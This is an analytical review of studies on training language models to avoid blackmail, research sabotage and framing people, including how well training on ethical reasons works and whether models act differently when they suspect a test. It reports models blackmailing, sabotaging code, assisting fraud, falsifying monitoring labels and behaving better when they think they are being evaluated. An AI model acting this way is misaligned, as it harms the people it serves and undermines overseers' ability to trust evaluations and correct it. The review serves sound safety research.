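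Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to do similar things reduced misconduct across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons for declining, misconduct fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much training text.

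This result is weaker support for explaining why than it looks, because the two sets of examples differed in more than their reasons. The researchers got the explanations by having a model write its replies under extra instructions, such as to be honest and to let people make the final decisions. Its replies may have shown better judgment as well as more reasoning. The researchers also tried several sets of instructions, and the 3% comes from the set that did best on the tests. A cleaner experiment would delete the reasons from the better replies and train a model on what remained.

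Explanations don't help in every task. Schmied and colleagues trained a small model on an expert's moves in a button-pressing game, either alone or with the calculations behind them, and it played about equally well either way. The moves follow a simple rule that the model could learn from the moves alone. In an ethical dilemma, however, the same refusal could come from concern for the victim, fear of being caught or a habit of declining anything odd, and an explanation shows the model which of these to learn.

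### Unfamiliar situations

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on conversations in which users asked for advice, such as how to settle a copyright dispute, and an AI gave careful answers based on Claude's *constitution*, the document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Three million tokens of this advice reduced misconduct as much as 85 million tokens of examples in which the AI itself faced dilemmas resembling the tests. The reduction depended on the quality of the answers. When the researchers skipped the step in which a model rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, misconduct was 19%, barely below where it had started.

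The advice also carried over better to other situations, as the model trained on it did best on a broader automated assessment of misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on dilemmas much like the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. The comparison between the experimental models is better evidence, because Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 differ in many ways.

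Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. Training on a large collection of both reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Models that could recall more of the constitution blackmailed less often. Knowing the constitution may have improved their conduct, but models trained on more documents also had more opportunity both to memorise the text and to absorb its examples. The models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they believe. They had learned some of the constitution as facts about a character without fully adopting it as their own view.

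*Self-CTRL* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a model has learned the principle its trainers intended. The study trained a Llama model to follow rules it had stated itself. Afterward, even a system that never saw the rules predicted the model's behavior more accurately, improving from 73.0% to 78.5%. The rules were vague, so the training may have taught the model to behave well generally without following any particular rule. The researchers also suspect that it sometimes followed its rules on the training examples but not on new ones.

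Models still misbehave in new situations. In later simulations, Anthropic found models from several developers sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying the labels used to monitor AI and coaching whistleblowers. Developers train their models differently, so we can't judge from these cases how well training on reasons works, but good results on the blackmail tests don't guarantee good conduct elsewhere.

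### Do the models know they are being tested?

A model might behave well because it recognises a test. In the study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, models often wrote that they might be under evaluation, and the researchers found evidence that this belief made covert actions less common. So part of the fall in covert actions from 13% to 0.4% may have come from the models getting better at spotting tests.

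To see how much this could matter, suppose a model suspects a test in 92% of runs and never acts covertly in those, but acts covertly in 5% of the rest. The measured rate would be 0.4% (0.08 × 5%). In real use, if the model never suspected a test, the rate would be 5%, which is still an improvement on 13%, but a much smaller one.

Awareness of testing is a less natural explanation for Anthropic's results with advice. The models finished their initial training before Anthropic published the blackmail scenarios, so the published scenarios couldn't have been in that training data. The advice examples also gave the models no practice at recognising such scenarios, whereas near copies of the tests might have. But a model can detect that a story is contrived without having seen it before.

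Noticing this doesn't always improve its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude Sonnet 4 treated the scenarios as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs do in science fiction. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, part of the original misconduct also came from the artificial setting, and the stories about well-behaved AIs may have worked by changing the model's expectations of how such stories go.
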